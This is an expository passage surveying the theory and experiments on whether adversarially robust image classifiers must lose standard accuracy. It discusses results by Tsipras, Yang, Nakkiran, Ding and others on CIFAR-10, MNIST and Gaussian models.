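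The experiments favour the constrained method, though less clearly than Robey and colleagues suggest. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ρ at 0.8, their network had a standard accuracy of 85.0% and an accuracy of 50.1% under a twenty-step attack. TRADES, with the same architecture, had 80.7% and 49.6%. They then froze the weight on standard loss and concluded that adapting it mattered. But a frozen weight of 0.1 gave 86.4% and 49.5%, better than the 86.0% and 48.4% of their adaptive run with ρ at 0.5. Raising the frozen weight to 1 should have favoured standard accuracy, but it lowered standard accuracy to 84.5% and accuracy under attack to 45.8%. AutoAttack lowered accuracy under attack by about three points for both TRADES and the network of Mądry and colleagues, so differences of half a point under a twenty-step attack can't settle which method is more robust. The gain of four or five points in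 standard accuracy over TRADES is harder to dismiss, but a frozen weight achieved that too.

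## The view that the data force a choice

If classifying some data accurately depends on details that an attacker can alter, no training method or amount of training data will produce a classifier that is both very accurate and very robust. The accuracy lost in robust training would then be due to the data. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for an example they constructed.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

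Each input in the example consists of $d+1$ numbers, called features, and has a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature is $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features comes from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it misses its mean by more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is more than 99.8% accurate, compared with 95% for the first feature alone.

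Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to $2\eta=0.06$. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the average then gives the wrong label more than 99.8% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. Tsipras and colleagues call the first feature robust and the others non-robust. A classifier that uses only the robust feature has 95% standard and robust accuracy.

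One might hope that some cleverer combination of the features gets close to 100% on both. Their theorem rules this out. For any classifier $f$, any $p$ from one half up to but not including 1, and any l-infinity budget of at least $2\eta$,

$$1-R_{\text{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,R_{\text{std}}(f)$$

So a standard accuracy of $1-\delta$ implies a robust accuracy of at most $p\delta/(1-p)$.

The proof is short. Let $A$ be the error rate of $f$ on unaltered inputs whose first feature matches the label, and $B$ its error rate on unaltered inputs whose first feature does not. Then

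$$R_{\text{std}}(f)=pA+(1-p)B$$

Consider the attacker who always subtracts $2\eta y$ from the weak features. Take an input with label +1 and a matching first feature. After the attack, its weak features have exactly the distribution that inputs labelled −1 normally have, so it looks like an unaltered input labelled −1 whose first feature is misleading. Answering +1 is right for the attacked input and wrong for its unaltered double. Averaged over both labels, $f$ is therefore right on attacked inputs with a matching first feature exactly as often as it is wrong on unaltered inputs with a misleading one, which is $B$. By the same reasoning it is right on attacked inputs with a misleading first feature with probability $A$. Its accuracy under this attack is

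$$pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B+pA\big]=\frac{p}{1-p}\,R_{\text{std}}(f)$$

The inequality holds because $1-p$ is at most $p^2/(1-p)$ when $p$ is at least one half. Robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under any single permitted attack, which completes the proof.

With $p=0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19. At 95% standard accuracy, robust accuracy is capped at 95%, and the classifier that uses only the first, strong feature reaches that cap. Each further point of standard accuracy lowers the cap by 19 points, so it is 76% at 96% standard accuracy and 19% at 99%, far below the 50% that a constant classifier achieves. By the attack-frequency formula, the classifier that averages the weak features makes fewer mistakes than the one that uses only the strong feature if an attacker targets less than about 5% of inputs, and not otherwise.

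The proof doesn't refer to a training set, and the bound holds even for the Bayes classifier, so more examples can't loosen it. The objective does matter. Tsipras and colleagues also work out which linear classifier results from minimising the support vector machine loss over the whole distribution, for $\eta$ of at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p$ of at most 0.975. Without an attacker in the objective, the classifier has over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adding an attacker makes it ignore the weak features, and its standard and robust accuracy are then both $p$.

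### The objection that p is below 1

The theorem needs $p$ to be below 1. If the first feature always matched the label, a classifier using it alone would have perfect standard and robust accuracy, and the bound would rule nothing out. With $p=0.999$, a classifier can reach 99.9% on both, so the conflict concerns only the last 0.1 percentage point. No classifier in this model is perfect on both because its designers chose a $p$ that excludes one. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say it conflicts with the common belief that people classify ordinary pictures both accurately and robustly.

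They give two answers. The first is that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. That would fit a $p$ below 1, but people also make mistakes for ordinary reasons, such as not knowing the classes well. The second is that even if a perfect classifier exists, present networks may get their accuracy from non-robust features, and robust training lowers accuracy by taking these away. This may well be true, but it is a different claim from saying that the data force a choice, because the loss would then be a shortfall in training, in the sense of the previous section, and better training could recover the lost accuracy.

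The theorem shows that data can force a choice between robustness and accuracy. Whether photographs do depends on how much of the information in them remains after an attacker alters them, and we can't learn that from the model.

### When two Gaussian classes conflict

The example above has two very different kinds of features, but the conflict can arise without them. A simpler model shows this, and also when the conflict disappears. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) analyses two equally common classes of normally distributed inputs with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$. Suppose that the coordinates are independent and each has variance 1.

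A linear classifier computes the score $w\cdot x$ and answers with its sign. For inputs of the positive class, the score has mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$. An attacker can lower it by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the straight-line length of $w$ for an l2 attacker and the sum of the absolute weights for an l-infinity attacker. Write $Q(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Then

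$$R_{\text{std}}=Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad R_{\text{rob}}=Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

With an l2 attacker, the second formula becomes $Q(w\cdot\mu/\|w\|_2-\varepsilon)$. Both errors now depend on $w$ only through $w\cdot\mu/\|w\|_2$, which is largest when $w=\mu$, so a single classifier minimises both. If $\mu$ has length 2 and $\varepsilon=1$, this classifier has a standard error of $Q(2)=2.3\%$ and a robust error of $Q(1)=15.9\%$. The best robust error is more than 13 points above the best standard error, but there is no trade-off between the two.

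The result is different for an l-infinity attacker. Suppose $\mu$ has one coordinate of 2 and 400 coordinates of 0.1, and the attacker can change each input coordinate by up to 0.1. The Bayes classifier again uses $w=\mu$, so $w\cdot\mu=4+400\times0.01=8$ and the length of $w$ is $\sqrt8\approx2.83$. The standard error is $Q(8/2.83)=Q(2.83)=0.23\%$. The absolute weights add up to $2+40=42$, so the attacker can lower the score by $0.1\times42=4.2$, and the robust error is $Q(3.8/2.83)=Q(1.34)=9.0\%$.

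A classifier that looks only at the large coordinate has a standard error of $Q(2)=2.3\%$. The attacker can lower its score by only 0.1, so its robust error is $Q(1.9)=2.9\%$. Its error is ten times the Bayes classifier's without an attack, but a third of the Bayes classifier's under attack.

No classifier has a lower robust error than this 2.9%. An attacker can shift every positive input by −0.1 in each coordinate and every negative input by +0.1, which moves the class means to 1.9 and −1.9 in the large coordinate and to zero in all the others. The 400 weak coordinates are then pure noise, and even the Bayes classifier for the shifted data errs with probability $Q(1.9)$. Bhagoji and colleagues obtain this bound as a special case of a general theorem on the lowest attainable robust error. In the Gaussian model, an l-infinity attacker can turn any feature whose mean is no larger than the budget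 into noise, however useful the feature would otherwise be.

The two classifiers are extremes, and the formulas also give the errors of classifiers between them, which put a smaller weight on each weak coordinate.

| Weight on each weak coordinate (large coordinate = 1) | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.05 (Bayes classifier) | 0.2% | 9.0% |

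Compared with the most robust classifier, the classifier trained with a weight of 0.01 has less than half the standard error, and its robust error is only a quarter of a point higher. On the striped data of the previous section, lowering one error by a point raised the other by a point. Here no classifier minimizes both errors, but a compromise loses very little.

Bhagoji and colleagues trace the conflict to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the shape of the data. An l-infinity attacker can change 400 coordinates as easily as one, whereas the noise largely averages out across them.

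An l2 attacker can also produce a conflict if the coordinates have different variances. Suppose there are two coordinates, one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the coordinates are equally informative. To use the small coordinate fully, the Bayes classifier has to give it ten times the weight of the large one, which makes the score sensitive to small changes in the input. With an l2 budget of 0.2, the Bayes classifier has a standard error of 0.23% and a robust error of 8.0%. The classifier with the best robust error gives the small coordinate only about 1.6 times the weight of the large one, and has a standard error of 1.1% and a robust error of 2.8%.

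### Unequal class sizes and a third class

Dobriban and colleagues return to the favourable case, with an l2 attacker and equal variances, but make one class more common than the other. They prove that for every classifier, some linear classifier with weights proportional to $\mu$ is no worse on either error. The only remaining choice is the threshold, and varying it traces the entire frontier.

The best threshold for robust error differs from the best threshold for standard error because an attack in effect moves the class means closer together, from $\mu$ to $\mu(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2)$. The harder it is to tell two classes apart from the input, the more weight a good classifier should give to which class is more common. One of their examples has a mean of length 1, a rare class that makes up 20% of inputs, and a budget of 0.5. The errors follow from their formulas:

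| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best for standard error | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Best for robust error | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always the common class | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does slightly worse than a constant one, and the most robust classifier does better than both. But the most robust classifier misses about 65% of the rare class without an attack and 81% with one, compared with 38% and 58% for the Bayes classifier. The improvement in overall robust error therefore comes entirely from the common class, and someone who cares about the rare class would consider the most robust classifier worse than the Bayes classifier.

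With three classes, the classifier with the lowest robust error may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian classes along a line and consider classifiers with two cutoffs, which label inputs "negative" below the lower one, "positive" above the upper one and "middle" in between. If the cutoffs are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker can move any input in the middle region into another region. No input is then robustly classified as "middle", but the attacker can still push inputs from the other two classes into the middle region. Making the region wider than $2\varepsilon$ or removing it is therefore better. They prove that removing it gives the lower robust error when the middle class is rare enough compared with the others, where the threshold depends on the distances between the means and on $\varepsilon$. A tiny change in the class proportions can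 therefore switch the best classifier abruptly from one form to the other.

The middle class need not be very rare. In one of their illustrations, it contains 30% of inputs and each outer class contains 35%. With means of −2, 0 and 2 and a budget of 0.5, the Bayes classifier has a standard error of 20.5% and a robust error of 39.9%. A classifier with a single cutoff at zero, which never answers "middle", has a standard error of 31.6% and a robust error of 34.7%. The best classifier that keeps the middle class has a robust error of 39.8%. The proof covers only classifiers with two cutoffs, so a classifier of another shape might do better still. But it shows that a moderate budget can favour never predicting one class, much as a very large budget favours a constant answer, while the other classes are still classified well.

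### A model trained on unlimited data

These results concern the best classifiers for a known distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a related result about trained models. A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models, and a linear transformer simplifies its central operation, attention. With its parameters fixed, Kumano's model receives labelled, unaltered examples of a new two-class task and must then classify another example that an l2 attacker has perturbed. All the tasks use Gaussian classes built from the same mean and covariance, with a different rotation for each task.

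The result depends on the number $r$ of distinct variances among the directions in which the class means differ. Formally, $r$ is the number of distinct eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for which $\mu$ has a nonzero component in the eigenspace. If the variances are all equal, $r=1$, and in the example above with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, $r=2$. The best standard classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the best robust one has weights proportional to $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the budget. These vectors point in the same direction when $r=1$ and in different directions when $r\ge2$.

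Kumano shows that a transformer with at least $r$ layers, trained on attacked inputs, approaches the best robust error on every new task as the numbers of training tasks and of examples per task grow. If $r\ge2$, the robust error of a transformer trained without attacks stays above the best by a fixed amount, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Adversarial training can lower standard accuracy, and this loss also persists in the limit. The theorem rules out insufficient data as an explanation within the model, but the conflict is still built into the Gaussian distribution.

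Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, it lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the spread between runs, and raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%. These networks had limited data, so some or all of the drop in standard accuracy might have causes that the theorem excludes.

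### Changing the pictures without changing the task

If the conflict comes from the data distribution, changing the distribution should change the conflict, even when the task stays the same. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They start from the fact that an invertible transformation of the inputs doesn't change the best achievable standard error, because a classifier can undo the transformation first. The best robust error can change, because the transformation alters distances between inputs while the perturbation budget stays fixed.

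They give an example with inputs spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional unit cube. If the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half, the perfectly accurate classifier has a robust error of $2\varepsilon$. An invertible rearrangement of the cube can make the label depend instead on whether the coordinates sum to more than $d/2$. The perfectly accurate classifier then has a robust error of at least $1-1/(4d\varepsilon^2)$. For inputs with as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the rearrangement raises the robust error from 6.3% to at least 92%, while the standard error remains zero.

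For real pictures, Ding and colleagues used a milder transformation called saturation, which pushes every colour value away from mid-grey, towards 0 or 1. At level 16, a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.91 and a value of 0.4 about 0.09. They trained new networks on saturated CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on pictures saturated in the same way. Up to level 16, ordinarily trained networks stayed almost as accurate as on the originals. Over the same range, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their standard accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Beyond level 16, their standard accuracy and their accuracy under attack were almost equal. Changing the brightness curve of the pictures, as camera software does, also changed robust accuracy considerably but barely affected the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

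MNIST's handwritten digits gave the same result in reverse. Their pixel values are mostly close to 0 or 1 already, and blurring the digits' edges lowered robust accuracy but left the accuracy of ordinary training unchanged. A network trained for certification on digits with every value rounded to 0 or 1 had 97.65% standard accuracy and a provable robust error of 3.00%, compared with 37.70% for the same method on the original digits.

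In the rounded digits, every value is 0 or 1, so if the budget is below one half, a classifier can round each value of the attacked picture and recover the original exactly. The best robust error then equals the best standard error, and the two goals cannot conflict. Saturation has part of this effect on photographs. In the example above, it turns a difference of 0.2 between two values into one of 0.82, while the budget stays at 0.03. This is a little like keeping the pictures and shrinking the budget, which helps explain the gain. It still supports the conclusion that robustness depends on how large the informative differences are compared with what the attacker may change.

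The distance between classes only partly explains robustness. Ding and colleagues rescaled original and rounded digits so that the average distance between classes matched that of blurred digits. At one such distance, a network's answers stayed the same under attack for 91.3% of blurred digits, 94.6% of rescaled originals and 98.6% of rescaled rounded digits. Letting the attacker go beyond the permitted range of colours made no comparable difference, so they ruled out the simpler explanation that values near 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room.

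Another experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 92.7% to 81.2% and gave 65.3% robust accuracy. When the researchers reduced the pictures to outlines, ordinary training reached only 88.3% standard accuracy, so the shading had carried useful information. But adversarial training then lowered standard accuracy by only 1.1 points, to 87.2%, and robust accuracy was 86.6%. The model of Tsipras and colleagues would predict this if shading is a non-robust feature and outlines are robust.

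These figures all come from trained networks, and nobody knows how close each network came to the lowest robust error possible on its data. A transformation might change how easily a network learns robust features as well as how many there are. On the CIFAR-10 variants, robust accuracy on new pictures kept rising as Ding and colleagues enlarged the training set, with no sign of levelling off, so those networks at least had not reached the highest robust accuracy their data allowed.

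### Fragile features in real images

The theoretical case is much stronger if ordinary pictures contain features that are useful and easy to alter. Tsipras and colleagues ranked the pixels of handwritten fives and sevens by correlation with the label, then trained a linear classifier without adversarial examples on only the top-ranked pixels. Beyond a certain point, adding pixels with weaker correlations improved standard accuracy but reduced robustness. With only a few strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was more robust than one produced by adversarial training.

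The evidence for deep networks is indirect. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 92.2%. Adversarial training reduced it to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with l-infinity budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, respectively. This pattern would appear if larger budgets made more features unusable, but larger budgets also make training harder. On MNIST, adversarial training at the smallest budgets slightly raised standard accuracy, as expected if the attacker can't yet alter any useful features.

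If a shortage of examples caused the loss of standard accuracy, the loss should shrink as examples are added. But Tsipras and colleagues found that with few examples, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added more, the benefit faded and then became a loss, which remained with the full training sets. This fits the view that the data force a choice, but they could not test beyond the full training sets, and the trend might reverse with far more examples.

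They also examined which pixels most affect a network's loss. Pictures of these pixels' influence look like noise for ordinarily trained networks, but follow edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. When an image is given a large perturbation computed to fool an adversarially trained network, it often looks to people like the wrong class. The two kinds of training evidently lead networks to use different features.

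In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether fragile features are useful. They altered training pictures very slightly so that an ordinarily trained network assigned each to a different, chosen class, and relabelled the pictures to match. The new labels look wrong to a person, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. When the chosen class was random, the visible object was unrelated to the new label, so the network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also identified real cats.

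This is good evidence that fragile features in photographs carry real information about the label and are not just accidents of one network, but it doesn't show that a classifier needs them. If the robust features in the same photographs predict the label equally well, a classifier could ignore the fragile ones without losing accuracy. This is the case $p=1$ in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

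## The view that one classifier can have both

The constructed examples don't rule out a classifier of photographs that is both very accurate and very robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses a measurement and a theorem to argue that such classifiers exist for standard image sets, and that the training methods are to blame for the accuracy lost in robust training.

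### Distances between classes

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are within 2ε of each other. The picture halfway between them is then within ε of both. A classifier can give it only one label, so the attacker can force an error on one of the two original pictures. Robustness at budget ε therefore requires classes more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart.

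They measured these distances in the l-infinity norm on four image sets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in nine classes. For each training and test picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label.

| Data | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
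|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε. On CIFAR-10, the distance is 0.212, or 54 of the 255 steps, so any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 steps in some colour value. Moving each by 8 steps brings them at most 16 steps closer.

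The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training pictures: two identical ones with different labels, and one that is clearly mislabelled. For Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues left out two very noisy pictures and three that appear twice, once labelled "cat" and once "dog". No classifier can be right about both copies of a picture when their labels differ, but so few cases hardly affect an error rate.

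Other papers have found much the same on other datasets. *OCCAM* (2024) reports only four duplicates with different labels among 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet. The margin is smaller when the classes are finer. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured a smallest distance of 0.067 between CIFAR-100 images of different classes. That is about 17/255, just over twice the usual budget of 8/255.

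### A classifier built from distances

For any r-separated data, there is a classifier that is correct on every input and stays correct under perturbations up to size r. The proof of this theorem constructs one.

Let $X^{(i)}$ be the set of all inputs that class $i$ can produce, including those that nobody has collected. Give each input $x$ one score per class, which is its distance to the class divided by $r$:

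$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\min_{z\in X^{(i)}}\|x-z\|$$

The classifier chooses the class with the lowest score, in other words the nearest class.

If $x$ moves to $x'$, its distance to a class can grow by at most the length of the move, because one way to reach the class from $x'$ is to go back through $x$. The same argument with $x$ and $x'$ swapped shows that the distance can shrink by at most that amount. So each score changes by at most $\|x-x'\|/r$. A function is locally Lipschitz with constant $L$ if small moves around a point change it by at most $L$ times their length, so these scores are locally Lipschitz with $L=1/r$.

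At a real input, the scores are also far apart. An input $x$ of class $y$ is at distance 0 from its own class, so $f_y(x)=0$. Every other class $j$ is at least $2r$ away, so $f_j(x)\ge 2$.

Now let the attacker move $x$ by at most $r$. No score changes by more than 1, and therefore

$$f_y(x')\;\le\;1\;\le\;f_j(x')$$

The true class still has the lowest score, and the classifier is right throughout the ball. (There is one loose end. If two classes are exactly $2r$ apart and the attacker moves an input exactly $r$ towards the other class, the scores can tie. Any budget below $r$ avoids this.)

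If the distance between classes measured on CIFAR-10 held for all pictures of its ten classes, an attacked picture would lie within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class. A single classifier could then have zero standard error and zero robust error, so all the robust error of today's networks would be avoidable.

The theorem does not apply to the constructed examples because their classes meet or overlap. The stripes in Zhang and colleagues' example touch. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the normally distributed features can take any value under either label, and the robust feature sometimes disagrees with the label.

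### From a sample to all pictures

The theorem covers every example a class can produce, but the measurements cover only some tens of thousands of pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since they found none when comparing the test and training sets.

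One of their own checks makes that argument look weaker. They gave the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels, and the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures fell to 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 from test to training set, both above 0.062. The average distance from a training picture to its nearest differently labelled neighbour was 0.476, compared with 0.479 for the true labels. Yang and colleagues stress the fall in the minimum, which suggests that pictures of the same class lie closer together. But the randomly labelled data still pass the separation test at the usual budget, even though nobody can predict random labels on new pictures, with or without an attacker. With 3,072 numbers per picture, 60,000 pictures are spread so thinly that differently labelled ones can be far apart even when the labels are arbitrary. The measurements do rule out one obstacle, a large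 number of near-identical pictures with different labels, but they can't show that the full classes are separated.

A learner also can't build the classifier in the proof, because it doesn't know the sets $X^{(i)}$. The obvious substitute is to measure distances to the training examples, which gives the nearest-neighbour rule. As Yang and colleagues point out, the two classifiers coincide only in the limit of infinite data. Park and colleagues tried the rule on raw pixels with l-infinity distance, and it mislabelled 21% of MNIST test digits and 82% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, without any attack. (They head the column "accuracy", but their text treats the figures as error rates, and the 95% for CIFAR-100 makes no sense otherwise.)

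They trace the failure to the spread within each class. Two pictures of the same class can be as far apart as any two pictures, so the nearest training picture often belongs to another class. They prove that the rule would be perfect if every class were narrower than the distance between classes, and they conclude that the conflict is inherent in the pixels. One might object on Yang's behalf that this doesn't follow, because ordinary networks label about 94% of the same test pictures correctly although the classes are just as wide. The failure of the nearest-neighbour rule is evidence that separation gives a learner little help, but not that no good classifier exists.

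### Smooth scores and new pictures

A neural network might still be unable to represent such a classifier. To check, Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test pictures, which they admit is an unfair advantage. On those pictures, the CIFAR-10 network reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack, and the SVHN network reached 100% and 99.90%. So a network of ordinary design can be correct and stable around almost every picture in a given collection. It is harder to establish whether it can do the same around pictures it has never seen.

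They then trained networks in the normal way and measured how smooth the scores were. For each test picture, they searched for the perturbation with the largest ratio of output change to perturbation size, then averaged these ratios. A lower average means smoother scores. The table gives their figures for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, with a ten-step attack and one training run per row. Gradient regularisation penalises steep slopes in the loss, and local linearity regularisation penalises bends in it. Robust self-training, in the version used here, adds the standard and adversarial losses with a fixed weight.

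| Training method | Steepness of scores | Standard accuracy, test | Accuracy under attack, training | Accuracy under attack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 94.7 | 91.4% | 26.6% | 22.1% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 23.8 | 83.9% | 85.3% | 41.8% |
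| TRADES, weight 6 | 13.1 | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the more robust methods produce smoother scores. That is broadly right, but gradient regularisation had half the accuracy of adversarial training under attack, even though its scores were almost as smooth. Smoothness isn't enough because the theorem also requires the true class to lead by a clear margin at the original picture, and a network with smooth scores can still have small margins.

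The two columns for accuracy under attack are more informative. Adversarial training produced a network that withstood the attack on 93.5% of its training pictures but only 43.5% of test pictures. Its standard accuracy was also 16 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 6 points for ordinary training. These networks can evidently learn robust answers for their training pictures, but they haven't learned a rule that generalizes to new ones. Too few training examples could cause this, as could a poor choice of network or training procedure.

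The conflict between accuracy and robustness nearly disappears on easier tasks. On MNIST, the larger of two networks reached 99.59% standard accuracy and 98.73% under attack when trained with TRADES, compared with 99.51% and 86.01% with ordinary training. On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 93.5% to 90.3%, with 82.3% under attack, even though the smallest distance between classes is 36 times the attack budget. The distance between classes is therefore not enough alone to predict how much robust training will lower standard accuracy.

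Because the robust networks did badly on new pictures, Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard remedy that switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. On SVHN it helped every robust method. With TRADES at weight 3, standard accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.0% and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, and the network's scores became smoother. On CIFAR-10 the results were mixed. TRADES with weight 6 gained 3.7 points under attack and 0.2 points of standard accuracy. Adversarial training and robust self-training each gained over 1.5 points of standard accuracy but lost 0.4 and 1.5 points under attack, respectively, and became less smooth.

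Yang and colleagues mainly emphasize the narrower gap between training and test accuracy. For TRADES with weight 6 on CIFAR-10, the gap under attack shrank from 42.7 to 26.5 points. Less than 4 points of that change came from higher accuracy on new pictures, and the rest came from lower accuracy on the training pictures. On SVHN, TRADES with weight 3 and dropout withstood the attack on about 70% of its training pictures, down from 88%. Most of its remaining error under attack therefore now comes from failing on the training pictures themselves, rather than from failing to generalize to new ones.

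The gains under attack remain when a stronger attack targets each wrong class in turn, which lowered the figures for TRADES by a few points both with and without dropout. These gains support the modest claim that the methods could be improved on both errors. They don't show how much improvement is possible, and the claim that the conflict isn't inherent depends on that.

### Tasks that only complex classifiers can solve

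A classifier that is both robust and accurate may exist but lie outside the family of classifiers that a training method searches. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, by Preetum Nakkiran, proves that this can produce a trade-off even when the data don't make one unavoidable.

The first of Nakkiran's two tasks is the one described earlier, in which an attacker shifts many weakly predictive numbers by one half each. Every number is +1 or −1 before the attack. The plain sum is almost always right without an attacker, but no linear classifier can bring its robust error near zero. Among those that simply add up a chosen subset of the numbers, there is a constant $\gamma>0$ such that

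$$R_{\text{rob}}+R_{\text{std}}^{\,\gamma}\ge 1$$

As the standard error of such a classifier approaches zero, its robust error approaches 100%.

A slightly richer classifier first rounds each number to the nearer of +1 and −1, which undoes the attack completely, and then adds up the results. Its error is close to zero both with and without the attack. Anyone who tried only linear classifiers would find a steep trade-off and might wrongly attribute it to the data.

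Rounding is an easy fix, but the second task shows that robustness can require far more computation. Let $z$ be a random string of $n$ zeros and ones, and let $g$ be a function that assigns each string a label and is extremely hard to compute. The classifier receives $z$ together with one extra number, which is ε if the label is 1 and zero otherwise. Without an attacker, the classifier can achieve zero standard error by reading the extra number. An attacker with budget ε can change that number to its other value, so the classifier then has to compute $g(z)$ from the string. For a suitable $g$, any classifier that does this noticeably better than guessing needs a running time exponential in $n$.

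This second task is r-separated, because strings with different labels differ by a full unit in at least one place. By Yang and colleagues' theorem, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists, but no computer could run it on a long string. Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature. A milder version of the argument needs only a function too hard for networks of the size in use.

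Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) reply directly to Yang and colleagues in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, with results on how large a neural network must be to be robust. They prove that a network with roughly $Nd$ weights can robustly fit any $N$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, provided that the budget is less than a quarter of the smallest distance between classes. CIFAR-10 meets that condition, so it is unsurprising that the networks trained on test pictures succeeded. But for some separated data, the network's size must grow exponentially with $d$ to bring robust error on new inputs below a fixed level, even though a flat plane separates the two classes perfectly.

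The construction again puts the label in a feature that a small change can erase. It starts with a grid of points on a plane and moves each point very slightly above or below the plane according to its label, which is chosen arbitrarily. Without an attacker, the classifier only needs to check which side of the plane a point is on. An attacker can push any point back onto the plane, and the classifier must then know the label of every grid point separately. With a spacing of 0.2 and eleven numbers per input, there are already $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, grid points.

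Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low robust accuracy because of this limit on what they can express, not because of the training algorithms. Their theorem doesn't establish this, since it shows only that separated tasks are hard in the worst case, where the labels have no pattern, and the labels of photographs surely have one. They also show that if the data lie on a surface with only $k$ dimensions, the network size needed is roughly exponential in $k$ instead of $d$. Depending on $k$, that could be a great improvement or still hopelessly large.

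### How far the border moves

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two-class classification with no limits on the family of classifiers. They compare the Bayes classifier with the classifier that has the lowest robust error, and ask how far apart their decision boundaries can be.

They call this comparison geometric accuracy. Each classifier defines a region, the set of inputs it labels 1. The distance between two regions is the largest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point of the other, within some bounded part of the input space (a local Hausdorff distance). A small value means that the two classifiers agree except in a thin strip along the border. Unlike standard error, which counts mistakes, geometric accuracy measures how closely the regions match in position.

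Morris and colleagues prove that the distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if the Bayes border is continuous and has no infinitely sharp spikes, though it may have corners. If the border is smooth, in a sense that depends on the attacker's norm, the distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. An earlier bound by two of them, $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, hardly shrinks with $\varepsilon$ when the dimension $d$ is in the thousands.

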